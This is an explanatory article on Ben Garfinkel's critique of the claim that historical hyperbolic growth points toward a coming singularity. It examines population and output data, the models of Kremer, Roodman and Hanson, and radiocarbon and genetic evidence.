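# Ben Garfinkel's critique of hyperbolic growth as evidence for a coming singularity

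## The claim that growth has always accelerated, and Garfinkel's answer

The world economy grows much faster now than it did in the distant past. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) used often rough estimates in which world population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, about 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence and the economy grew mainly by adding people, so total output followed much the same path. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimated that gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The latest doubling of GWP took 19 years.

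Hardly anyone disputes that economic growth sped up, but people disagree about the pattern. One view is that a single process has operated since the start of farming, in which the economy grows faster as it gets larger. Extending that curve gives infinite output on a finite date, often somewhere in the 21st century. Some people take this as evidence for a coming "singularity", meaning that date or, more loosely, an explosion of growth around it. The other view is that growth sped up once, around the Industrial Revolution, and that the millennia before it contain no trend worth extending.

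In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a September 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the historical evidence does not favor the first view over the second. Growth here means growth in total output, not in output per person, which barely changed before the Industrial Revolution.

### How a curve reaches infinity

One equation covers both ordinary and accelerating growth:

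growth rate = a × size^b

The constant a scales the growth rate, and the exponent b sets how strongly that rate responds to size. If b is zero, growth is exponential, so the percentage rate never changes and every doubling takes equally long. At 0.1% a year, each doubling takes about 693 years. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the percentage rate rises with size.

If b = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size. An economy that again starts at 0.1% a year takes 500 years to double. It then grows at 0.2% a year, so the next doubling takes 250 years, and the one after takes 125. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time never passes 1,000 years, however many doublings there are. After 990 years the economy is 100 times its original size and grows by 10% a year, and in year 1,000 it becomes infinite.

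For any positive b, solving the equation gives

size at time t = starting size × (1 − b × g × t)^(−1/b)

where g is the starting growth rate. The bracket hits zero, and size hits infinity, when t equals 1/(b × g). So the time left is always 1 divided by b times the current growth rate. A smaller b postpones the date without removing it. From the same 0.1% start, b = 0.5 gives 2,000 years and b = 0.1 gives 10,000.

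No real economy or population can be infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the date at which it gives an infinite value.

The rule also assumes that the current growth rate lies on the curve, which makes its forecasts rather unreliable. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half. With b = 1, the rule applied in 1968 would have put infinity about 48 years away, in 2016. Applied to growth of about 1%, it puts infinity about a century away.

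### From a doomsday joke to a forecast

The most famous use of the equation was to model world population rather than output. In *Doomsday* (1960), Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, all in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted it to 24 population estimates going back to the time of Christ. Most biologists assumed that crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster's group supposed that creatures able to communicate might instead form, in effect, one big coalition against nature, so that a larger population would grow faster. Their fit gave an exponent b of about 1.01 and a date for infinite population of 2026.87, which they gave as Friday 13 November 2026.

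They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of the day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in the first two cases the error was about a quarter of the time then remaining.

The predicted date, November 13, 2026, has now passed. At the start of 2026 the fitted formula implied a population of roughly 200 billion, while the actual figure that year was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The exact day was never serious, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the passing of the date does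 not by itself refute it. The growth rate does, because population would already have to be growing by about 18% a year to become infinite even by 2032, the far end of that margin.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but the population growth rate had started falling a quarter of a century earlier. The projections stayed close because population had been above the curve (3.7 billion in 1970, where the formula gives 3.3 billion), and the curve didn't catch up and overshoot until the 1990s. A formula can therefore match population levels well for decades after the underlying growth process has changed.

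Cohen argues that von Foerster went wrong by not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is slightly unfair to the 1960 paper, which ends by discussing how a society might deliberately hold down its birth rate, for instance by taxing large families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads that discussion as the real message and the doomsday as tongue-in-cheek. But the 1960 paper does not suggest that rising incomes might lead to smaller families without such a policy.

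It also gave no economic reason for the acceleration. Kremer supplied one in 1993 and extended the population series back a million years. In 2019 the blog Slate Star Codex published an essay that helped spread the idea among longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Garfinkel cites the essay as a particularly clear summary. In June 2020 Roodman published a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Roodman used GWP instead of population, added randomness to the equation, and got a median date of 2047 for GWP to become infinite. Roodman did not take this as a literal prediction, and called it a "paradox" that a good description of the past should lead to an impossible future.

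### Kremer's feedback, step by step

Kremer's explanation combines two old ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows to the limit that technology can support. The second is that more people means more inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population produces more inventions and everyone can use all of them.

Start with production. Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If landowners' share of output is one third, labour's share is two thirds, and

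output = A × P^(2/3)

Dividing by P gives income per person, A / P^(1/3). With the same technology, more people on the same land means less for each.

The model then adds the Malthusian assumption that there is some level of income per person, not necessarily the bare physical minimum, at which population neither grows nor shrinks. When income rises above that level, population grows until income has fallen back. If this adjustment is quick, income per person stays constant, which requires P^(1/3) to grow at the same rate as A. Population is then proportional to A³, so it grows three times as fast as technology. Because income per person is constant, total output grows at the same rate as population, which is why a theory of population growth can also serve as a theory of GWP growth.

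The last piece is the production of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × P^λ × A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology per year, and δ is a constant for how inventive people are. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people looking for ideas. At λ = 1, doubling the number of people doubles the number of ideas they find. Below 1, it less than doubles them, because people get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search. At φ = 1, each discovery is a constant percentage improvement on what came before. At φ = 0, it is a constant absolute addition, so its percentage effect shrinks as technology advances. Below 0, new ideas become harder to find as more are found.

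Divide both sides by A to get technology's growth rate, δ × P^λ × A^(φ−1). Because A moves with P^(1/3), it can be replaced, and the population growth rate turns out to be proportional to P raised to the power

b = λ + (φ − 1)/3

This is the general exponent in Kremer's paper, with slightly different symbols and the one-third share that Kremer calls a generous estimate for land. The simplest version, λ = φ = 1, gives b = 1, so growth is exactly proportional to population. Setting λ = 1 and φ = 0 gives b = 2/3, which is still hyperbolic. Acceleration is fairly robust within the model, since with λ = 1, φ would have to fall to −2 before b reached zero.

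Several pairs of values produce the same b, so population history alone is not enough to distinguish them. Kremer used modern rates of productivity and population growth to choose between them and arrived at λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, which again gives b = 1. His direct estimates of b from the million-year population series ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the data and whether he included the last two decades. He advised treating these estimates with caution because quite different exponents fitted nearly as well.

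Because ideas eventually cross borders, the theory does not imply that populous countries should be rich, or even inventive. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. Kremer tested the theory using a natural experiment in which ideas could not travel between regions. Around 10,000 BC the melting ice caps raised the seas and nearly cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and hence presumably by initial population. The Old World came first and the Americas second. Mainland Australia was ahead of Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island the inhabitants had died out. If size made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would fall in this order by chance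 one time in 24.

Kremer's comparison of the regions is suggestive evidence for the link between population and ideas, and it does not depend on estimates of the world's ancient growth rate. But it is one experiment with five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The model also fits the ranking of the regions better than it fits the actual numbers. When calibrated to the Old World, it gives the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, while the estimate Kremer uses is 0.36.

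Kremer was not forecasting a singularity. He acknowledges in a footnote that his simple equation leads to infinite population in finite time, and he built his full model to avoid this. In the full model, population growth has an upper limit. Once technology grows faster than population, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then slows, and for plausible values of λ and φ the growth of technology and income eventually settles down too. To predict future explosive growth from Kremer's model, one must also assume that something other than a growing population will restore the feedback loop in which better technology speeds up further technological progress.

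### What Garfinkel concluded

Garfinkel describes the write-up linked in the post as informal, the product of a hobby project that got out of hand. His main target is Kremer rather than Roodman, and he wrote nearly all of it before Roodman's report appeared. Roodman, Paul Christiano (an AI researcher who defends the accelerating curve) and Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex essay, all commented on an earlier version.

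Garfinkel examines the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that from at least the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Roodman had mostly compared hyperbolic growth with constant exponential growth through all of history, which almost any record of the last few centuries contradicts. Garfinkel compares it with a step-change in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. This alternative is harder to rule out because growth speeds up after about 1700 in both accounts. They differ over the earlier period, when only Kremer's theory requires the growth rate to rise.

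In the post's summary, Garfinkel is confident that growth increased around the Industrial Revolution, but finds "approximately nothing" to show that the increase continued a long-standing hyperbolic trend. He considers a one-off transition "at least as consistent" with the record. He says most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable, and that even taken at face value, most of them do not clearly show the hyperbolic trend. The best-grounded ones are "at least weakly in tension" with it.

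Garfinkel then turns to Kremer's model, where he is more tentative. He says the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when more recent data are used for a key parameter, though this depends on the estimation method. He also thinks it probably exaggerates how much innovation drove premodern growth, based on "some shallow reading" in the history of agriculture. He concludes that there is less reason to expect a future explosion of growth than one might otherwise have thought.

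Replying under Garfinkel's post, Roodman identified a real weakness in how it set up the question. A growth rate proportional to size means b = 1, but any b above zero is enough for a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate for GWP since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. Showing that b is not 1 would therefore count against Kremer's simplest model but leave the question in the post's title open. Garfinkel agreed that b > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He explained that the project had begun with b = 1 and never fully switched over, which left the document confusing and potentially misleading in places. The objection does not restore the case for a hyperbolic trend, since Garfinkel also doubts that the premodern data show b above zero. But each piece of evidence has to be checked for whether it bears on b = 1 or on b > 0.

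In an addendum to the post, Garfinkel renamed the two rival views. "Stable Dynamics" holds that the same forces drove growth from the first farmers to the 20th century, with growth rates generally rising, if unevenly. "Phase Transition" holds that the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast after a barrier fell, or a tipping point or new feedback arrived. Garfinkel leans towards the second view, mostly because of the work of economic historians and how different industrial economies look from farming ones, but grants that it is vague and inelegant and says that the addendum presents only one side. Garfinkel describes "a state of empirical ignorance" on the growth data themselves, and in an exchange with Christiano claims only that the transition story is "at least comparably plausible".

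## Check where the figures for past population and output come from

Most countries took their first modern census in the 19th century or later, so every earlier figure for world population is an estimate. Most of the estimates in this debate trace back to one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978).

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry traced who borrowed figures from whom. Kremer took most of his population series from the atlas, added United Nations figures from 1920 onwards, and used several estimates Edward Deevey published in 1960 for the time before 10,000 BC. In 1998 the economist Bradford De Long combined Kremer's series with modern data on income per person to estimate world output over the last million years. The economist Robin Hanson then used De Long's output figures to model history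 as a series of separate growth modes, each with its own typical growth rate. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known tables of historical GDP, also drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. Newberry's preferred population database, HYDE, is essentially the atlas with better recent numbers.

People who fit one accelerating curve and those who fit several growth modes largely use the same estimates of past population and output, so agreement between the series is weak evidence that any of them is right. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world population totals match earlier ones largely because of how they constructed them.

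Output is calculated by multiplying population by income per person, so an error in population causes an error in output. Roodman's first GWP figure, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is 4 million people times $400 each. If there were really 8 million people, output was twice as large. In De Long's series, an error in population can also affect income per person, because he estimated earlier incomes from the relationship between income per person and population in the 19th and 20th centuries.

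The subsistence income is an assumption. A historian's essay, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but doubts that the premises generally held at any given time. For example, most people seem to have lived better under the Roman Empire and worse in Sparta. Such differences matter less over the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1800, because population grew more than a hundredfold, but they could distort a comparison between one millennium and the next.

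### What the atlas rests on

Garfinkel could trace Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC only to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Those years make up about four fifths of the time between the first farmers and 1700, the period the two accounts of growth disagree about. The evidence for earlier times is no better. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate of the world's population before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

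From 400 BC the atlas has a graph for each country or region. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), by the economist Timothy Guinnane, examines these graphs and the text around them, and shows that most of the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about the guesswork, joking that they hadn't "just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They admitted having nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the 19th century, but printed earlier figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BC, though the sources they had were a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

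Where they lacked evidence, they often applied one country's population trend to another. Afghanistan's population is exactly half of Iran's in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Between the years 1 and 1000, 35% of countries share the same growth figure. A world total built this way is based on far fewer independent pieces of evidence than the number of countries suggests.

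McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly by saying that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve", which they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane infers that they wanted their figures to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, nobody can use the atlas to test whether growth was constant. A test that detects no acceleration before 1500 may only reflect their assumption, which is a problem for Garfinkel's regressions on these data as well as for Kremer's. Garfinkel gives his regressions little weight for much the same reason, calling many of the data points something close to "armchair guesses".

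McEvedy and Jones also reasoned circularly when they inferred populations from economies. They based early estimates for Poland on "likely" population densities, meaning the densities they thought such an economy would have. Maddison then preferred their African figures to older ones because McEvedy and Jones had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". If they gave a region more people because they believed its farming had improved, a researcher who later finds that population rose with technology has learned only what they believed about the region. This makes their figures weaker evidence for Kremer's theory, in which population tracks technology.

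Guinnane also objects to the atlas's rounding. It rounds populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those from 1 to 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and larger ones more coarsely. Portugal's listed population rises 39%, from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500. With this rounding, the true rise could be anywhere from about a fifth to about three fifths, even if both estimates were otherwise perfect. Economists usually assume that measurement errors are unrelated to the true value, which lets them predict how the errors will distort a result. Here the errors tend to grow with the population, so the usual predictions fail.

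Such problems can change published findings. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian reported in 2011 that the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World. About three quarters of their African observations came from splitting the atlas's regional totals among modern countries. When Guinnane dropped those countries from one of their main regressions, the estimated effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

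Rounding hardly affects the world totals, since the atlas rounds figures above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. The guesses and assumed growth rates matter much more, and later research has only partly replaced them. Estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact once ran from 1.2 to 18 million. Scholars have since narrowed the range, but the highest estimate is still about five times the lowest. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

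### How much depends on the year 1

The case for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on the figure used for the world's population in AD 1. Christiano made this clear in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, even though he defends the accelerating curve.

He first supposed that population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years, it would have gone through 10,000/1,700, or about 5.9, such periods. Multiplying by five that many times gives

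5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

In Kremer's series, the world had about 170 million people in AD 1. If the population had grown as fast before AD 1 as it did afterward, it would have multiplied by 13,000 between 10,000 BC and AD 1. It would then have been only about 13,000 in 10,000 BC, when Kremer's series has 4 million. That is impossible, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

Christiano then supposed that the figure for AD 1 was too low, and that population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation gives

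2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

World population could quite plausibly have grown a hundredfold over the 10,000 years before AD 1. Kremer's figures imply about 40-fold growth, and nobody knows the population in 10,000 BC well enough to rule out the higher number. If the higher number is right, the evidence that growth sped up is very weak.

Christiano's two cases differ in their end dates as well as in the amount of growth, and the end date accounts for much of the difference between them. He preferred to stop by 1500 because growth was already fast in the following two centuries. Anyone who thinks that growth sped up only twice, with farming and with industry, has to count those centuries as part of the second change. In Kremer's series, population grew 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500. Growth at that rate from 10,000 BC would have multiplied population about 450-fold by AD 1. That is still much more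 than 40-fold, so his figures do show some acceleration before 1500.

But a modest error in the figure for AD 1 would be enough to explain the acceleration. If the world had about 230 million people then instead of 170 million, and Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 were right, population would have grown by about 0.04% a year both before and after AD 1. Christiano thought the AD 1 figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

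He provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point about these data, but it did not change his overall view much. Discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than the accelerating curve implies. The remaining evidence is the acceleration since 1500, which the better data show clearly, and the much slower growth of the distant past.

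### Estimates from genes

Garfinkel also looked for evidence that did not depend on the atlas, including genetic evidence. Researchers can estimate when the mutations that people carry today first arose. If many date from around 20,000 BC and few from around 15,000 BC, for instance, the population may have shrunk in between.

Genetic studies measure "effective population size", which is not a head count. It is the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. For humans it is roughly 10,000, according to *An addendum on effective population size* (undated), although more than 8 billion people are alive. Brief collapses lower it a great deal. If a population numbers a million for nine generations and a thousand for one, its effective size over all ten is only about 9,900.

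A commenter under Garfinkel's post pointed out that total population and effective population size can even move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better farming wipes out a distant tribe and takes its land, the total population may grow quickly while genetic diversity, and with it effective population size, falls. Studies of ancient DNA suggest that such replacements were common. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in effective population size would be a rough guide to growth in total population. He conceded that the commenter was most likely right, and that the genetic datasets probably could not be used to infer trends in total population.

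### Estimates from dated remains

The other independent evidence comes from archaeology. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone. Archaeologists collect these dates for a region, spread each one over the range of years in which the sample might have died, and add up the results for each year. More people light more fires and leave more bones, so a century with more dated remains probably had a larger population. The method gives relative population sizes, not absolute numbers.

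Several things besides population can change the count of radiocarbon dates. Old deposits are more likely to have decayed or washed away, which makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast. People sometimes burned wood that was already centuries old, so the dates come out too early. Archaeologists take more samples from conspicuous sites. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has also varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert measurements into calendar years. Lab Manager's *A Statistical Fix for Archaeology's Dating Problem* explains that the shape of this curve can produce apparent changes in population, and describes a newer statistical method that tries to separate them from real ones.

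Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, tested the method against skeletal evidence. They took 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 European regions and aligned the regions by when farming arrived. To keep heavily sampled sites from dominating, they counted each phase of occupation, up to 200 years long, only once. They also allowed for farming settlements having two to eight times as many people as foraging ones.

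For comparison, they examined skeletons from 101 cemeteries. Among those aged five or older, they calculated the share aged 5 to 19, which tends to be higher when birth rates are high. The median share rose from 16% before farming to 27% after it. Both the skeletons and the radiocarbon dates indicate that population grew faster once farming arrived. The radiocarbon dates then show a general collapse within a few centuries. The cemeteries show a dip only about 2,000 years after farming arrived, and it was not statistically significant, so the skeletons are stronger evidence for the growth than for the collapse.

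Garfinkel read several papers of this kind but did no statistical analysis of his own, because he found the population curves hard to reconstruct. In most of the published graphs he saw short, steep surges, which the papers often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many of the graphs, population then stayed flat or fell. Over the few thousand years around each surge, average growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the world between AD 1 and 1500. One would expect this pattern if growth came in jumps and had no steady upward trend. But a period chosen because it contains a surge will show unusually fast growth. And if different regions surged at different times, the world total could still have risen fairly smoothly.

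Christiano distrusted the radiocarbon method most for the shift from foraging to farming, which was where it mattered. When foragers become farmers, they change how they live and what they leave behind, so the number of dated remains could jump without a matching jump in population. He had already lost confidence in the genetic estimates after looking into them, and he expected to lose confidence in the radiocarbon estimates too. He also suspected that some papers had placed the start of "intensive agriculture" wherever the curve began to rise. Garfinkel did not know whether they had. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are more or less useless for choosing between the two accounts, and he thought the other datasets probably were useless.

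Alex Lintz, who had worked with Garfinkel on the project, later did the statistical analysis in a master's thesis, which is a useful first test but not a decisive one. Lintz found a few jumps, long periods of stagnation and no clear overall pattern until the last few hundred years. China's population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began there. Larger populations did not seem to lead to faster growth, a link that Kremer's theory depends on. Lintz acknowledged weaknesses in the thesis, having been ill for much of the writing and rushed the end, but believed the main results would hold after some minor corrections.

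Roe and Hinz's 2024 conference paper, *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, combined a worldwide database of radiocarbon dates with expert estimates of when farming began in each region. Its preliminary results show that populations declined after farming began in several separate parts of the world, but not everywhere, and that the declines varied widely in size and timing. Roe and Hinz suggest that local conditions determined whether a population boom was followed by a decline.

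Farming may not have raised the long-run growth rate. Archaeology Magazine's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* reports on an analysis of charcoal hearths left by hunter-gatherers in Wyoming and Colorado. Their population grew by about 0.041% a year over the long run, about as fast as that of European farmers in the same period. Robert Kelly, one of the researchers, suggested that climate or biology, rather than how people got their food, regulated population growth for most of the past 12,000 years. If Kelly is right, neither better technology nor larger populations did much to speed up growth during that time.

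## Compare a single accelerating curve with separate growth modes

Most of this argument uses the ancient population figures, even though they are unreliable. The growth rates below take those figures at face value. They come from the population series that Roodman compiled in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his GWP forecast. The series uses McEvedy and Jones's atlas up to 1400 and mostly Maddison's figures after that.

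| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–3000 BC | 5 to 14 | 0.05% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 14 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 168 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 168 to 265 | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 438 | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 438 to 603 | 0.16% |
| 1700–1820 | 603 to 1,042 | 0.46% |
| 1820–1900 | 1,042 to 1,563 | 0.51% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,563 to 2,528 | 0.97% |
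| 1950–2019 | 2,528 to 7,620 | 1.6% |

Growth was extremely slow at first and has sped up a great deal since 1500. The pattern in between is much less clear. Population grew more slowly between AD 1 and 1000 than in the previous millennium, even though it was much larger by then.

### Garfinkel's regressions

In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes testing these older figures by fitting the equation growth rate = a × population^b to a series starting in 10,000 BC. He then added later data points one by one to see how the estimate of b changed. The estimate was not significantly above zero until the series reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

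An interval that stops at 0.5 rules out b = 1, which counts against Kremer's simplest model. But it contains 0.3 and 0.4 as well as zero, so it does not reject b > 0, which Garfinkel and Roodman agreed was the more important hypothesis. The regression fails to detect acceleration before 1700, but it does not show that there was none. Garfinkel explained that he had mostly tested the atlas figures for b > 0 and the radiocarbon graphs for b = 1, because he thought the graphs could provide at least weak evidence about whether b was zero or one.

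The result also depends on how the data points are weighted. The first point, for 10,000–5000 BC, covers 5,000 years, while many later ones cover a century or less. When Garfinkel weighted the points by the length of time they covered, b was significantly above zero for most end dates, though still below one. The first point was mostly responsible for this significance. Without it, b was again not significantly above zero until the end date reached roughly the Industrial Revolution.

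Rough arithmetic with the table shows why one point has so much influence. From 5000–3000 BC to 1500–1700, the typical population rose about 60-fold and the growth rate about threefold, which implies a b of about 0.28. Starting from 10,000–5000 BC instead, population rose about 115-fold and the growth rate about 36-fold, which implies a b of about 0.75.

Garfinkel sets the first point aside because it roughly corresponds to the beginning of farming, when a theory of separate growth modes also predicts a change. That is reasonable, but a defender of the single curve could reply that the curve predicts very slow growth in a very small population.

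Garfinkel also found that, from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve fitted the data better than a hyperbola with b = 1. When he included the figure for 10,000 BC, both curves fitted about equally badly.

Garfinkel defends stopping at 1700, even though the later data are better, because he thinks the later data hardly help to test Kremer's theory against its rivals. He does consider them useful for extrapolating a trend. Roodman was less sure, since the idea that more people produce more inventions also comes from economists who were trying to explain modern growth.

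### How a step can pass for a hyperbola

Garfinkel distrusts fits to the whole of history mainly because of a hypothetical example in which there is no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. Growth in this series jumps once and never accelerates gradually. Yet a regression of growth on size gives a b significantly above zero, because growth is zero in all the early observations, when the population is small, and 2% in all the later ones, when it is larger.

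A positive b estimated from all of history mostly shows that growth is faster now than it used to be. Garfinkel thinks people have read too much into Kremer's finding that b is about 1 over the full dataset.

Roodman thought this went too far, because Garfinkel's example ignores the errors the fitted curve would leave. If we assume only that population equals some curve plus an error, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. To judge one curve better than another, we also need an assumption about the errors, usually that they are independent of each other. A wrong curve tends to violate this assumption by missing in the same direction several times in a row.

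A hyperbola fitted to Garfinkel's invented series would put growth too low just after 1700 and too high later, because its growth rate would keep rising while actual growth stayed at 2%. Checking for runs of similar errors could therefore reveal the step. Kremer did check his errors, and Garfinkel replied that he had meant to criticize only the main regressions.

Garfinkel accepted the broader complaint that he had never said what would count as confirming the hyperbolic hypothesis. He then proposed, as a minimum standard, that the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5 when using accurate population data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a plausible treatment of random shocks. The upper end of his own interval was about 0.5, so the result is borderline even by this standard, though his analysis started from 10,000 BC and used a simple treatment of the errors.

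Roodman made the same complaint about nearly everyone who has fitted curves to this history, except Kremer. But he also granted that, because the data are so poor, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman's own model tries to state the errors properly. In simplified form, it is

growth rate = s × size^b + δ + random shock

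The constant s plays the same role as a in the basic equation, and the constant δ allows for steady depreciation, such as the loss of useful knowledge. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one affects all later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also reduces later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Kremer's method instead gave each interval between observations a separate error, so it did not account for how early shocks build up over long intervals.

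To compare the two methods, Roodman generated artificial histories with b set to 0.552 and used both methods to estimate b from each history. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.05 with the new method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

Shocks greatly affect the timing of growth. Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC twenty times. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one run, but in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. A single accelerating curve is therefore compatible with an industrial revolution at almost any time in recorded history.

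For GWP since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses one figure per decade after 1950, because annual figures contain short-term fluctuations that could lower the estimate. Using annual figures, or starting a million years ago, gives values between 0.43 and 0.63. Shifting the ancient figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty gives 0.49 to 0.62. For population alone, b is 0.56, about half the 1.03 that Kremer found with his method. So the finding that b > 0 is fairly robust when the data include the Industrial Revolution, but the finding that b = 1 is not.

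The model also easily rejects constant exponential growth, but this does not answer Garfinkel, whose alternative is a step.

The model seems to fit well at first, with actual GWP mostly staying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Roodman then ran a stricter check, fitting the model only to data before a given date and simulating forward to see where the next actual figure fell. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some of the faster growth. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations.

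If the model were right, a high percentile would not help predict whether the next one will be high. In the preferred fit, Roodman found a pattern between successive percentiles that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The percentiles rise through the 19th century and fall steadily from 1960.

This looks a lot like what you would expect from fitting a hyperbola to a step, with growth faster than the curve predicts just after the change and slower later. It doesn't prove there was a step, since shocks lasting a century could produce the same pattern on a single curve. But Roodman had asked whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around a smoother trend, and concluded that within this model they could not. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he wrote that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

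The percentiles probably understate how poorly the curve fits recent growth. Roodman's fitted constants imply average growth of about 7% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 2019, but actual growth that year was about 3%. They also imply random shocks of about 10 percentage points a year at that size, whereas annual growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. With so much noise in the model, a few decades of slow growth look like ordinary bad luck.

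Roodman posted the technical paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but it is still dated June 15, 2020, its data end in 2019, and its main estimates match those in his plain-language summary from 2020. The chance that an economy starting in 10,000 BC never explodes is 1 in 100 million in the summary and about 1 in 6 billion in the paper, but both are practically zero.

### Hanson's growth modes

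The best-known alternative to a single curve comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the May 2000 revision, Hanson fitted world output over the last two million years, using De Long's series with different estimates for prehistory.

The simplest form of the model adds several exponential curves together. Each grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing curve that starts out tiny makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the whole. Hanson needed four:

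| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The unnamed mode doesn't correspond to any obvious kind of economy. Hanson thought it was there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to describe. With three curves, the fit was visibly worse.

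A second version therefore lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

When c is 1, this is the plain sum. When c is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger, and when c is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson estimated c at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which is fairly sharp, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which is extremely gradual. This version needs only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years.

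Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-curve sum and 1.7% for the three-mode version, against 10% for the best hyperbola. The comparison is biased toward the growth modes because both versions have eight adjustable numbers, against two or three for a simple hyperbola, and more adjustable numbers nearly always reduce the error. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola without random shocks, which is easier to beat than Roodman's model.

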